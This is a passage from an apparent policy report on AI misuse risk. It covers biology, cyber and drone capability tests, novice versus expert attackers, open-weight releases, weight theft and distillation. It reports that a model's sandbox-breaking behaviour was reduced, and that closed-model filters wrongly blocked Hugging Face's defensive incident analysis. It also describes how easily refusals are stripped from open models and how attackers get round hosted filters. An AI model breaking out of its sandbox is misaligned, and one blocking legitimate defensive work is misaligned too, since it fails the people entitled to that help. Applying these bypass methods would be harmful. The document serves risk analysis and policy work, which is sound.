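The CB-2 threshold is harder to interpret, partly because Anthropic has reworded it. According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record on the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, the threshold used to cover models that could assist "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". It now covers models that could replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic describes this as a clarification, though its August 2026 *Risk Report* lists it as an updated threshold.

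If that summary is accurate, a model could help an expert team a great deal and still fall short of CB-2. Something like this seems to have happened with Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Anthropic judged that the model did not reach the CB-2 threshold, but found the judgment much less clear than before and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. An outsider who learns only that a model is "not CB-2" could easily miss that it might still give such help.

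Anthropic has since released Claude Mythos 5.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, which share the same model. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable, the widely available version, blocks most biology research requests and passes them to Opus 5, while organisations can apply for access to Mythos. This makes it harder for a novice to use the most capable model for biology research, but Opus 5 is also a CB-1 model, so its filters matter too.

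### Cyberattacks need no laboratory

Obtaining materials is hardly a barrier to a cyberattack, since an attacker needs only a computer, access to a model and money to run it. The model can do the hands-on work. An attack would be more likely to cause financial damage than deaths. NotPetya, malicious software that the US government blamed on Russia's military, caused around $10 billion of damage in 2017, ten times the threshold for a catastrophe.

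The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into and steal from. Each step depends on earlier ones, so a model has to sustain a long operation. With the same computing budget, GPT-4o, from 2024, completed 1.7 steps on average, and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026. With about ten times the budget, Opus 4.6 completed roughly 16. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish all 32 steps. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps across all 10.

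The effect of the budget matters for who benefits, because an operator can buy more computing time without understanding anything about networks, so money can partly replace skill. Zhang makes the related point that earlier tests with small budgets underestimated what a paying attacker could do.

However, the simulated network had no defenders, and models were not penalized for setting off alarms. The results therefore show what a model can do to a weakly protected company once it has a way in. Large banks and power companies employ people to watch for intruders, and the simulation does not show how a model would fare against them.

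Newer models are better at finding flaws in software, which is an important part of the work. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6 percent of 1,829 already published flaws in a test by Anthropic, while Opus 5.5 without its safeguards found 81.3 percent. Some of those flaws may have appeared in the models' training data. Defenders use the same ability to repair their software, and Mozilla credits successive Claude models with reducing the number of bugs left to find in its Firefox browser.

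### Drones in a simulator

Conventional weapons fall between biology and cyber because a model can write the software, but somebody has to build the device. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (September 2026) tests models on the software. In each test, a model writes the flight code for a simulated small drone, sees the result, and revises the code before the next flight. It has a fixed number of flights and no human help or internet access.

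| Task in the simulator | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 5% |
| Hit a similar vehicle driving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 0% |
| Drop a load within five metres of a marked, still target | nearly all | 92% | nearly all | 92% |
| Do the same with a weaving target in gusty wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | almost none |

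The strongest models do well on the easy versions of the tests and mostly fail the hard ones. None could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, surrounded by decoys or trying to escape. When the simulator cut off satellite navigation, Opus 5 got about a third of its flights to within five metres of their destination, but no model could handle the most aggressive false signals. An open-weight model did much worse than the leaders in the same tests, though better than Sonnet 5 at dropping loads.

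Anthropic thinks these results understate what a determined person could do, because that person would have help, web searches and real test flights. That is plausible for the software. But the simulator's images were simpler than real ones, and in the vehicle test the researchers marked the target for the model at the start. The tests also didn't measure how much more the model helps than existing software does. The Yemeni cell's use of Claude Code for its rockets shows that real groups find such help useful, but its test flight failed, which shows that code alone isn't enough.

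The same study tested whether models can find people. Mythos Preview typically missed by 37 kilometres when guessing where outdoor photographs were taken. The best players of GeoGuessr, a game of guessing locations, miss by about 151 kilometres, although they play with different pictures. The model also took about 11 minutes to analyse a collection of social media posts that an analyst would need two and a half hours just to read. These abilities make surveillance and assassination easier, but they add less to mass killing, since someone attacking a crowd doesn't need to find a particular person.

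Small drones kill few people each, so a group would need many of them to cause mass casualties. Self-steering software could spare the group from training a pilot for each drone. The group would still have to buy or build the drones and arm them, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing to remain an important constraint for now.

### Many novices or a few skilled teams?

Researchers and developers disagree about whether AI adds the most danger by making a very large number of untrained people barely capable or by making a few skilled teams much better. Describing attackers as "novices" or "experts" hides much of this disagreement, because attackers differ in more than their training.

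Zhang surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers and found that they differ widely in the attackers they describe. Amazon's policy mentions "a non-subject matter expert" for biological and similar weapons, Meta's covers both small unskilled cells and well-resourced expert groups, and at least three policies describe no attacker. To make assumptions about attackers explicit, Zhang proposes scoring them on six attributes. The table shows the taxonomy's two worked examples and adds scores for Aum Shinrikyo. Only Aum Shinrikyo's score for money comes from Zhang.

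| Attribute | Lowest and highest levels | Radicalised graduate researcher | Criminal hacking group | Aum Shinrikyo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with AI | Simple prompts; inventing new methods | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | None |
| Knowledge of the field | None; complete mastery | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 3 or 4 of 5 |
| Organisation | One to four people; over 100 with lasting structures | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
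| Infrastructure | Public resources; large permanent facilities | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Money | Under $1,000; over $10 million | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Time | Under a day; over six months | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The graduate researcher already knows the science, so AI would help mostly with planning and logistics. It would help the hackers mostly by teaching them about their target, which they know little about. Calling both "moderately capable" would hide this difference. The scoring is still a matter of judgement. For example, Zhang gives the researcher a 2 for skill with AI, which means running one's own copy of a model, but describes somebody with little experience beyond ordinary chatbots, which sounds like a 1.

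One reason to worry about novices is that there are so many of them. Very few people are trained virologists, and those who are have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice their preparations. If a model could replace the training, the people able to attack would include anyone angry enough to try. Anthropic describes this concern when it writes that capable models "could raise novices to the level of experts".

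People who worry more about skilled teams reply that an attacker has to clear every barrier, so a novice who gets excellent advice still fails at lab work, getting materials or delivery. An expert needs less help and can use it better. Hong and colleagues suggest this difference as one explanation for their own result, because an expert can ask precise questions and reject wrong answers. They also cite studies in which AI sped up the work of trained researchers.

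An example with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose 10,000 untrained people would attempt a mass killing over some period, each with a one-in-a-million chance of success, and 20 skilled teams would do so, each with a one-in-a-hundred chance. Without AI, the expected number of successful attacks would be 0.01 from the novices and 0.2 from the teams. If AI doubled the teams' chances, it would add 0.2 attacks. To add more than that through the novices, it would have to multiply their chances by more than 21. The Boston trial suggests a factor of about 1.4 per task. Even if five such gains compounded fully, the combined factor would be only about 5.4, and the trial's estimate for its three central tasks together was 1.3.

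But if each novice started with one chance in 100,000, AI would only have to triple the novices' chances to match the effect on the teams. Nobody knows the starting rates, because hardly anyone has tried and almost nobody has succeeded. The number of skilled teams that want to kill indiscriminately is just as uncertain, and in many years there may be almost none.

The two views make different predictions. If novices are the main danger, the police should see a growing number of failed amateur attempts with chemical or biological weapons before one succeeds. Later trials should show untrained people finishing whole sequences of laboratory work, and filters that keep basic help from anonymous users should prevent a lot of harm. If skilled teams are the main danger, there may be very few warnings. Novices' results in trials could stay the same while models speed up professional research, and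 filters designed for novices would miss the most dangerous users. Checking who the users are and what laboratories they work in would do more good than those filters. The scientists who used Claude for potentially dangerous biology despite Anthropic's restrictions fit the second view somewhat better, but nobody has shown that any of them wanted a weapon.

For now the answer probably depends on whether a person or the model does the hands-on work. In a cyberattack the model does most of it, so AI can make an unskilled person dangerous. The results from AISI's network support this first view. In biology a person still does the hands-on work, which favours the second view. That could change if novices get access to automated laboratories that carry out a model's instructions. Hong and colleagues say their results may not hold for models connected to such tools.

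Aum's biologists fall somewhere between novice and expert. Zhang borrows the term "sub-expert" from the weapons scholar Ouagrham-Gormley for someone with advanced scientific training who has never developed a weapon. Such people can do the hands-on work and understand the answers they get, and a good adviser could correct mistakes they wouldn't notice themselves. Knowledge may be the main barrier for a group with Aum's money, patience and intent, so AI could help such a group more than it helps a novice without them. The Boston trial can't test this, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience.

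## What changes when a model's weights are public?

The novices in the Boston trial used models with their safety filters switched off. Ordinary customers of a hosted service don't get that version, so they have to bypass the filters to get the answers they block. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them and remove the refusals, or get a copy from someone who already has.

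A company can publish a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it can't take them back, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They work for Concordia AI, which focuses on AI safety, and for Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models, so they aren't opposed to openness. If a published model gives dangerous answers, its developer can issue a corrected version, but the people who want those answers will keep the old one.

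The developer also loses the kind of usage records that revealed most of the known cases of misuse, and has only indirect signals left. It can look for patterns of abuse on its hosted version and watch which altered copies people post publicly. It can also put hidden marks in the weights so that investigators can recognise a copy later, though a capable person can remove them.

Tse and colleagues sort the people who might misuse an open model into four ascending levels: ordinary users, who rely on tools that others have made; skilled developers with a single powerful machine; professional teams; and organisations with about as much money and computing power as the original developer. The operator of a hosted model can turn some of these people away, but publishing the weights gives all of them access at once. If one professional team removes a model's refusals and posts the result, an ordinary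 user can download it without any special skill. The difficulty of altering a model therefore limits who does it first, but has much less effect on who ends up with the altered version.

A model's size is more of an obstacle, because the largest open models need expensive hardware and people who know how to run it. Tse and colleagues therefore expect misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced actors. But anyone with money can rent computers, and smaller models improve quickly. *Open-weight models*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports that models small enough for a consumer graphics card are a year or less behind the best models.

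### How well refusals survive

Tech Against Terrorism launched its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark at the United Nations in July 2026 and published results for more than 130 models in October. The researchers gave the models hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. They scored each model from 0 to 100 on how consistently it refused, with more weight on the more serious subjects. Three in five models failed, meaning that they scored below 90 or gave at least one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

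Unmodified open and closed models scored about the same, so developers of open models don't seem to train them to refuse less. But every model that had been altered to remove its refusals failed. The score of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B fell from 97 to about 3. When the researchers said they were terrorists planning a vehicle attack, the original model declined to help and the altered copy listed 18 points of advice, according to CBS News.

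Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a list of 18 points can be mostly obvious. Tech Against Terrorism describes the benchmark as measuring whether a model "hands over what was asked", not whether anyone could act on the answer. Many refusals were also weak before any modification. An unaltered open-weight model helped at least seven times as often when the researchers claimed to be researchers instead of terrorists.

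The altered copies appear quickly. Tech Against Terrorism found stripped versions of popular open models online less than three days after the originals came out. In one case last summer, people were advertising a stripped version of an Alibaba model within a day. The researchers ran it on a laptop, and it answered requests about producing a toxin and explosives. Hugging Face, the largest public repository of AI models, hosted more than 29,000 entries in late September that advertised models as uncensored or free of safeguards. (That isn't 29,000 dangerous models. Many are probably small, old, or near-copies of one another.)

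University of Waterloo's *Tests raise fears open AI models could be 'used at scale'* (2026) reports that engineers at Waterloo and the research group FAR.AI tested 21 of the most popular open-weight models and could defeat the safeguards of all of them. A team at the American research organisation RAND looked specifically at biology. Steph Guerra, the molecular biologist who led the study, told RAND in an interview that the open models the team evaluated were quite comparable in capability to the best models, and that removing their safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost".

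Guerra describes getting information out of a model as one small step on a long path to an attack, and she doesn't conclude that an attack is now easy. The RAND study therefore shows that open weights remove the obstacle safeguards were meant to create, but not how much of the total difficulty of an attack that obstacle accounted for. Guerra says the risk from start to finish is very hard to test.

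Tse and colleagues report that most current methods for making safeguards hard to remove fail after a small amount of further training. The most promising approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, since nobody can restore knowledge the model never had. In recent studies, models trained this way resisted tampering far better than models that had learned the material and then learned to refuse, and they did no worse at unrelated tasks. But a user can still supply the missing information, for instance by giving the model a scientific paper. The method also seems better suited to biology than to hacking, because a model that can write and repair software already has most of the skills needed to find flaws in it. Guerra isn't sure that tamper-proof safeguards will ever exist.

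If refusals are this easy to remove, it makes sense to test a model without them before releasing it. OpenAI did this in August 2025, before it published gpt-oss-120b. Its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The copy still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. It was also at most slightly better at biology than the open models already available.

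The result is now mostly of historical interest because newer models are more capable. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, gpt-oss-120b scores 140.8, while Kimi K2.6, published by the Chinese company Moonshot in April 2026, scores 151.6. OpenAI's method is still good because it measures what an attacker could get out of the weights. Few developers test for this. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four kinds of evaluation suited to open models and reviewed 37 model families from 2025 and early 2026. One family met all four standards, and most met none.

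### How far behind are the open models?

Between January and May 2026, the best open models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points on Epoch AI's index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The gap seems to be longer for cyberattacks. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that two Chinese open models were four to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

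| When and by whom | Ability | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025, Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026, Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026, AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks, two Chinese models | 4 to 7 months |
| September 2026, Epoch AI | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| October 2026, Epoch AI | Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

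The real gap may be larger than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares public tests with private ones, whose questions developers can't have seen, and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month gap into one of seven or eight months. However, private testers often use outside companies to host the open models, and a badly configured host makes a model look worse than it is. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, says standard tests also use a very simple set-up, without the coding tools that developers train their models to use, so the tests may misjudge what open or closed models can do in practice.

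None of these figures covers biology, where the gap could be short. By November the open model GLM-5.2 had scored 56 percent on text-only questions about practical virology, while Claude Opus 4.6 had scored 48 percent in February on questions with images. The scores can't be used to calculate a lag because the questions differ, but they are consistent with Guerra's description of open models as comparable.

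The average lag is also a poor guide to when open-weight models will reach a particular capability level. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's index when OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 reached 148.2 in January 2026, and Kimi K2.6 passed GPT-5 with 151.6 on 20 April, 256 days after GPT-5's release. That was more than twice the average lag. But if the level that mattered had been 151, GPT-5 would have fallen short, and the wait would have started later, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 at the latest. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months. The scores are also uncertain by several points, so someone could reasonably treat Kimi K2.5 as GPT-5's equal and get a lag of less than six months.

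### From a dangerous closed model to an unguarded copy

Suppose a closed model crosses a danger threshold on day 0. It can find and exploit flaws in common software well enough that a small group using it could do a billion dollars' worth of damage. The provider has good filters, so few attackers get much help from the model. The table shows what happens next if open models are four or seven months behind.

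| Event | Four-month lag | Seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| A closed model crosses the threshold | Day 0 | Day 0 |
| A developer publishes an equally capable open model | Day 120 | Day 210 |
| A copy without refusals is online | Day 123 | Day 213 |
| A model with the same ability runs on consumer hardware | About day 365, or earlier | About day 365, or earlier |

Refusals add three days to the wait in this example. Almost all the delay comes from the time it takes to build an equally good open model, which is why small improvements in safeguards would hardly change the dates. (The table ignores theft, which could bring a copy into circulation much sooner.)

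What matters to defenders is how long they need. If they need *D* days to prepare, the lag is *L* days and stripping a model takes *s* days, they are exposed for

*D* − (*L* + *s*) days,

or not at all if the result is negative. A software company that fixes its flaws in 60 days finishes in time on either timeline. A hospital that takes 200 days to install the fixes is exposed for 77 days if the lag is four months, and isn't exposed if it is seven. A law that makes every DNA supplier check its orders for dangerous sequences might take two years to pass and enforce. In that case the exposure is 607 days or 517 days, and the difference between the two lag estimates matters very little.

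These calculations assume that everybody learns about the threshold on day 0. If the company takes two months to notice what its model can do, a four-month lag leaves defenders only two months. Early warning works best when the developer gives defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Epoch AI measured a lag of six to seven months for cyber tasks, which would put an open equivalent in October or November 2026. This date is projected from an average and has all the weaknesses described above.

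The months of waiting also carry some risk, because fixing a flaw can reveal it. The makers of open-source software often publish a repair in their code before the update reaches users. An attacker with a model that can turn the repair into an attack doesn't have to discover the flaw, but does have to strike before users get the update. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 could do this with repairs to the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 per working attack. It succeeded for six releases, and the victim would have had to click only once.

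In biology, the RAND team's defence plan has nine measures, which Guerra groups under four aims: controlling access to information, keeping materials away from attackers, detecting misuse early, and responding to an attack and tracing it. An unguarded open model mostly defeats the first aim. The other three still work after day 123, but the measures they need are slow to put in place. Guerra thinks most of the dangerous thresholds in biology still lie ahead (Axios, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). If she is right, governments can start on the slow measures before day 0, which would help far more than an extra month or two of lag.

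A developer can also delay the publication of weights by releasing a model in stages. Citing the risk of misuse, Z.AI first let selected security companies test GLM-5.3, then opened hosted access more widely, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues recommend staged or restricted release for models of intermediate risk, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report, also rejects a simple choice between open and closed. Staged release gives defenders a head start while preserving openness, but the weights still become public, as they did for GLM-5.3, which produced the Firefox attacks.

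### The case for publishing

In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face staff tried to use advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, to analyze the attackers' code and find out what it had done. The safeguards on those models misclassified the work as an attempt to build an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used Chinese open-weight models instead.

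The case shows that refusals can delay a defender. A filter based only on the request often can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder, because both ask how the same malicious code works. Someone whose servers are under attack can't wait a week for a provider to approve an exception. Yacine Jernite, who leads Hugging Face's work on machine learning and society, uses the case to argue that people shouldn't equate a stripped model with a harmful one.

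In a letter the same month, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies granted that such models have "real and distinct risks", but argued that attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and rehearse attacks. They also expect more people to find and repair flaws if more can examine the models.

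Tse and colleagues add several benefits unrelated to attacks. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers, so patients' data stays on site. Speakers of small languages can adapt a model themselves when its developer never would. Some research on how models reason, and on how to make them safer, needs direct access to the weights. For example, outsiders could run the Waterloo tests, which showed how fragile the safeguards were, only because they had access to the models. Openness also spreads power, because if all capable models were closed, a few companies in one or two countries would decide who may use them and on what terms.

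Attackers also get round the filters on closed, hosted models, as former Boko Haram members described, and Guerra says one should always assume that someone can circumvent any single safeguard. The fair comparison is therefore between an open model and a hosted model with imperfect filters.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, disagrees that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. He thinks they are at least as likely to make it harder. Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to those who run open ones, so both sides have money at stake. Their arguments therefore need closer examination, but shouldn't be dismissed for that reason.

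The defenders' argument is strongest for cyberattacks. A programmer with a good model can find a flaw, repair it and send the repair to millions of users, so the same tool helps both sides. Defenders still have the slower job, because they have to protect every hospital while the attacker needs only one that hasn't updated. Selected access to closed models could probably serve a large bank just as well as open weights if the bank signs up in advance. A small company, or one in a country the provider doesn't serve, might end up in the same position as Hugging Face in July.

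The argument that public weights help defenders is weaker for biology. Defence against a pandemic consists of vaccines, hospitals, protective equipment and checks on DNA orders, most of which a model can't provide by itself. A model may speed up vaccine design, but clinical trials and manufacturing still take time. The people who do this work are also relatively few and easy to identify, so a provider could give them special access without publishing the weights.

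Few participants in this debate want a complete ban on open-weight models. Tech Against Terrorism (2026) says it isn't calling for one and would rather change how models are tested and distributed. It wants developers to make refusals harder to remove, and public repositories to stop hosting models whose refusals have been removed. Jernite welcomes the benchmark but says some of the recommendations are incompatible with open research. Taking the altered models off the main repositories wouldn't stop a professional team, but it would stop some ordinary users, who depend on others to remove the refusals, until copies turned up elsewhere.

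### When each release justifies the next

The most persuasive argument for publishing a particular model is that doing so adds almost no risk when equally capable models are already public, while keeping it closed would give up all the benefits of openness. This argument is correct for a single release.

The American company Reflection relied on this reasoning when it published Beam, its first open-weight model, in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's risk as "Limited" for biological weapons, chemical weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. This rating means that the model doesn't materially favour attackers over defenders, and doesn't materially expand the threats "relative to comparable open-weight models". Because the comparison is with other open models, the standard changes whenever someone publishes a better one.

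Reflection compared Beam with 12 of them. The biological results were mixed:

| Test | Beam | Best other open model | Beam's rank of 13 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory work with dangerous human pathogens | 61% | 60.7% | 1 | 31% |
| Practical virology, text only | 52% | 56.4% | Tied for 3 | 21.1% |
| General molecular biology | 48.5% | 59.3% | 8 | 33% |
| Designing DNA fragments for later assembly | 82.1% | 100% | 11 | Not given |

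Reflection's conclusion follows from its definition. Beam scored highest on the pathogen questions, but by only 0.3 points, so its release added almost nothing to the open models people could already download that autumn. Yet all 13 models beat the experts, who each answered only questions in their own field, and the lowest-scoring model got 48.3 percent. If the baseline is instead a world without such models, Beam is a large improvement, because it is about twice as good as the typical expert on these questions.

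Reflection also ran a small trial in which twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Moonshot's Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans on paper. Nine of the ten Beam users scored zero, as did eight of the ten Kimi K3 users. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, and one Kimi K3 user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference. Reflection concluded that neither model materially helps novices.

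The low scores support that conclusion for typical novices, and they match the Boston trial. But the study compared two open models and had no internet-only group, so it couldn't measure what either model added to ordinary research. The group was also too small to rule out rare successes. If Beam gave real help to one novice in twenty, a group of ten would include no such novice about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). Averages can also hide the one person who matters, such as the Kimi user who scored 56.

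Beam refused 64.6 percent of high-risk biology requests, a better result than most open models achieved. Ten of the other models refused less than 36 percent. These refusals help as long as people use Beam as Reflection published it, but an attacker has no reason to do that. Careful selection of training data is the more durable safeguard. Reflection filtered out personal data and sexual content, and says it plans to use filters aimed at individual harms in future models.

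Suppose every developer publishes a model if it is no more than 5 percent more dangerous than the best one already available. After 15 releases that each add the full 5 percent, the best available model is about twice as dangerous as at the start (1.05 to the fifteenth power is 2.08), though nobody decided that doubling the danger was acceptable. The danger ratchets up because each release raises the baseline for judging the next and none can be taken back. Reflection doesn't claim that its rule works this way, but this would happen if every developer used the rule and models kept improving.

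Comparisons with closed models can also understate how much an open-weight model adds to the risk of misuse. A hosted model has filters and a provider who watches for misuse, so its abilities aren't available to attackers in the same way. A developer might overlook this difference when arguing that its model adds little because a hosted one can already do the same things.

Tse and colleagues argue that an open model should count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower level of capability than a hosted one, because more people can misuse it and fewer controls remain. In the earlier example, 20 of 200 would-be attackers got usable help from a hosted model. If eight in ten could run an open model with its safeguards removed, 160 would get usable help. To keep the total at 0.2 successful attacks a year, each of them could have only a one in 800 chance of succeeding, instead of one in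 100. The open model would therefore have to be far less useful to an attacker than the hosted one to be equally safe. The numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for any filter on the hosted model that stops most attackers.

Their framework doesn't say how much lower the thresholds should be. It also bases the amount of testing on how a model compares with the best closed models, so a release well below them needs only light checks. If open models always stay a few months behind, they could qualify for lighter checks indefinitely while their abilities keep growing. Kimi K2.6 was several points behind the best closed models when it came out, but it scored higher than GPT-5, the leading model of the previous August.

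To guard against this, the framework sets "red lines", outcomes so dangerous that a developer must suspend the release however its model compares with others. It also has developers check periodically whether many small increases have added up. Both protections work only if someone measures danger from a fixed starting point, such as what people could do with no AI or with the models of a particular year. In the example above, a rule that allowed a total increase of 20 percent over the starting level would have stopped the releases after the third.

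A fixed limit is harder for a single company to accept. If Reflection had kept Beam closed, it would have lost its product with little gain in safety, because attackers could still have downloaded GLM-5.2, which did nearly as well on the pathogen questions and better on the virology ones. A fixed limit makes a real difference only if it prevents the release of the first model to cross it. That requires the leading open developers, most of them Chinese, to agree on the limit before any of them reaches it.

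## How does AI capability spread when nobody decides to release it?

An agreement on when to publish a model covers only releases the developer chooses to make. A capability can also spread without the developer's consent, through theft, copying or a stolen password. The best-known precedent is nuclear. In the mid-1970s A. Q. Khan left his job at a uranium-enrichment company in the Netherlands and took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan, where he used them to build up the country's enrichment programme. From the 1980s his network sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

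Khan sold to governments, not armed groups, but his case shows how hard it can be to tell a state's deliberate act from its negligence, a distinction Robert Litwak draws in the Wilson Center study. In 2004 Khan said on television that Pakistan's government had never approved the sales. The Northwest Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that few people outside Pakistan accepted this, and SpaceWar reported that Khan later retracted it.

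Researchers who studied the network didn't settle the question either. *A review of Nuclear Black Markets* (Mian, 2007) summarises a dossier from the International Institute for Strategic Studies, a London think tank. The dossier describes Khan as sometimes a government representative and sometimes an independent businessman, and concludes that the government "should have known" what he was doing. Its editor, Mark Fitzpatrick, told the Pakistani newspaper Dawn that a former army chief had encouraged sales to other countries, but the dossier treats the Libyan sales as almost entirely private business. Dawn also reports that another research group, the Institute for Science and International Security, called the network "essentially a criminal operation" but added that investigators had not determined how far officials were involved.

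Pakistan faced very few consequences for the sales. The Bush administration wanted its help against al-Qaeda and, in Litwak's account, evidently decided not to impose sanctions.

Litwak distinguishes deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation, from deterrence by denial, which keeps the weapon out of reach. He thinks punishment is poorly suited to theft, since the United States would hardly retaliate in kind against Russia because terrorists had stolen a Russian bomb. The United States mostly funded denial instead. By early 2013 an American programme had helped Russia deactivate 7,613 warheads. Another provided about $100 million for nuclear security in Pakistan, although Pakistan never let American experts into its nuclear sites.

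Denying access is also the obvious approach for AI, but companies hold the weights of the leading models. A thief can therefore steal the weights without any government being at fault, unless weak regulation counts as negligence.

### Stealing the weights

A thief who copies a model's weights can easily remove its refusals, just as someone who downloads published weights can, and the developer can't switch off the copy in either case. If the thief rents computers from a data centre, the data centre could switch it off. NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that large models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. A government that runs the stolen model in its own data centre avoids that risk.

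*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, is the standard work on the theft of model weights. It lists 38 kinds of attack, ranging from tricking an employee to a military takeover. The chance of success depends heavily on the attacker. In the report's example, an amateur might have less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the software around a model, while the most capable state might have more than an 80 percent chance.

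The report also defines five security levels, each matched to a class of attacker. According to *Security*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, level 1 keeps out amateurs, and level 3 keeps out criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes level 5 as security that could plausibly defeat a top-priority operation by the world's most capable cyber powers.

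The leading companies don't claim to be that secure. When Anthropic tightened its security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it did not expect to stop sophisticated insiders or governments that specifically target the company. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), Anthropic still acknowledged both weaknesses in its August 2026 risk report and maintained that no leading developer had reached the required level of security.

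In December the Financial Times reported that security assessments put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 3 or just below. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, has given a similar assessment on the record. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* quotes her as saying that the companies "are not even fully" at level 3.

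If that is right, a terrorist group would probably fail to steal the weights on its own, while a government like China's might succeed. That gap in ability may shrink, because Nevo expects in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will make attackers with fewer resources more capable. A model that is good at hacking could then help someone steal its successor.

Better security costs money, and Rosen says it would also require companies to isolate their systems from outside networks and limit what employees can access, which could slow down their research. A company that does this while its rivals don't could fall behind. This is a reason to agree with Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, that the companies should "be required to do a lot more".

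Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of weights, but there have been related cases. The consulting firm Gladstone AI learned that somebody had stolen intellectual property in an attack on a top American company's AI data centre, according to TIME's *Exclusive Report*. American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with taking over 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software while secretly working for two firms in China. He pleaded not guilty. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* adds that a colleague scanned Ding's badge to make him appear to be in the office during long trips to China.

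Files like these don't contain a finished model, but they help someone who already has researchers and a lot of computing power to build one. That is more likely to be a rival company or a government than a militia. This know-how is also harder to guard than weights, because an insider can pass some of it on in a brief conversation, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out.

### Learning from another model's answers

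Distillation copies what a model can do without needing access to its weights. Researchers put many questions to a strong model, called the teacher, and train a weaker one, the student, to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Anthropic objects to covert distillation, in which a competitor uses fake accounts to collect answers on a very large scale. The teacher's reasoning is the most valuable material because it shows the student how to reach an answer.

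In its September 2026 report, Anthropic accuses seven laboratories in China of doing this to Claude. It gives figures for five of them.

| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
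| Zhipu (Z.AI) | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

The other two laboratories are SenseTime, which allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a shell company to resell access to American models and keep the conversations. Anthropic attributes the campaigns to the laboratories "with high confidence", but it competes with them and doesn't measure how much any of their models gained. The Next Web reports that a US intelligence advisory also named six Chinese firms, and that Beijing rejected those claims.

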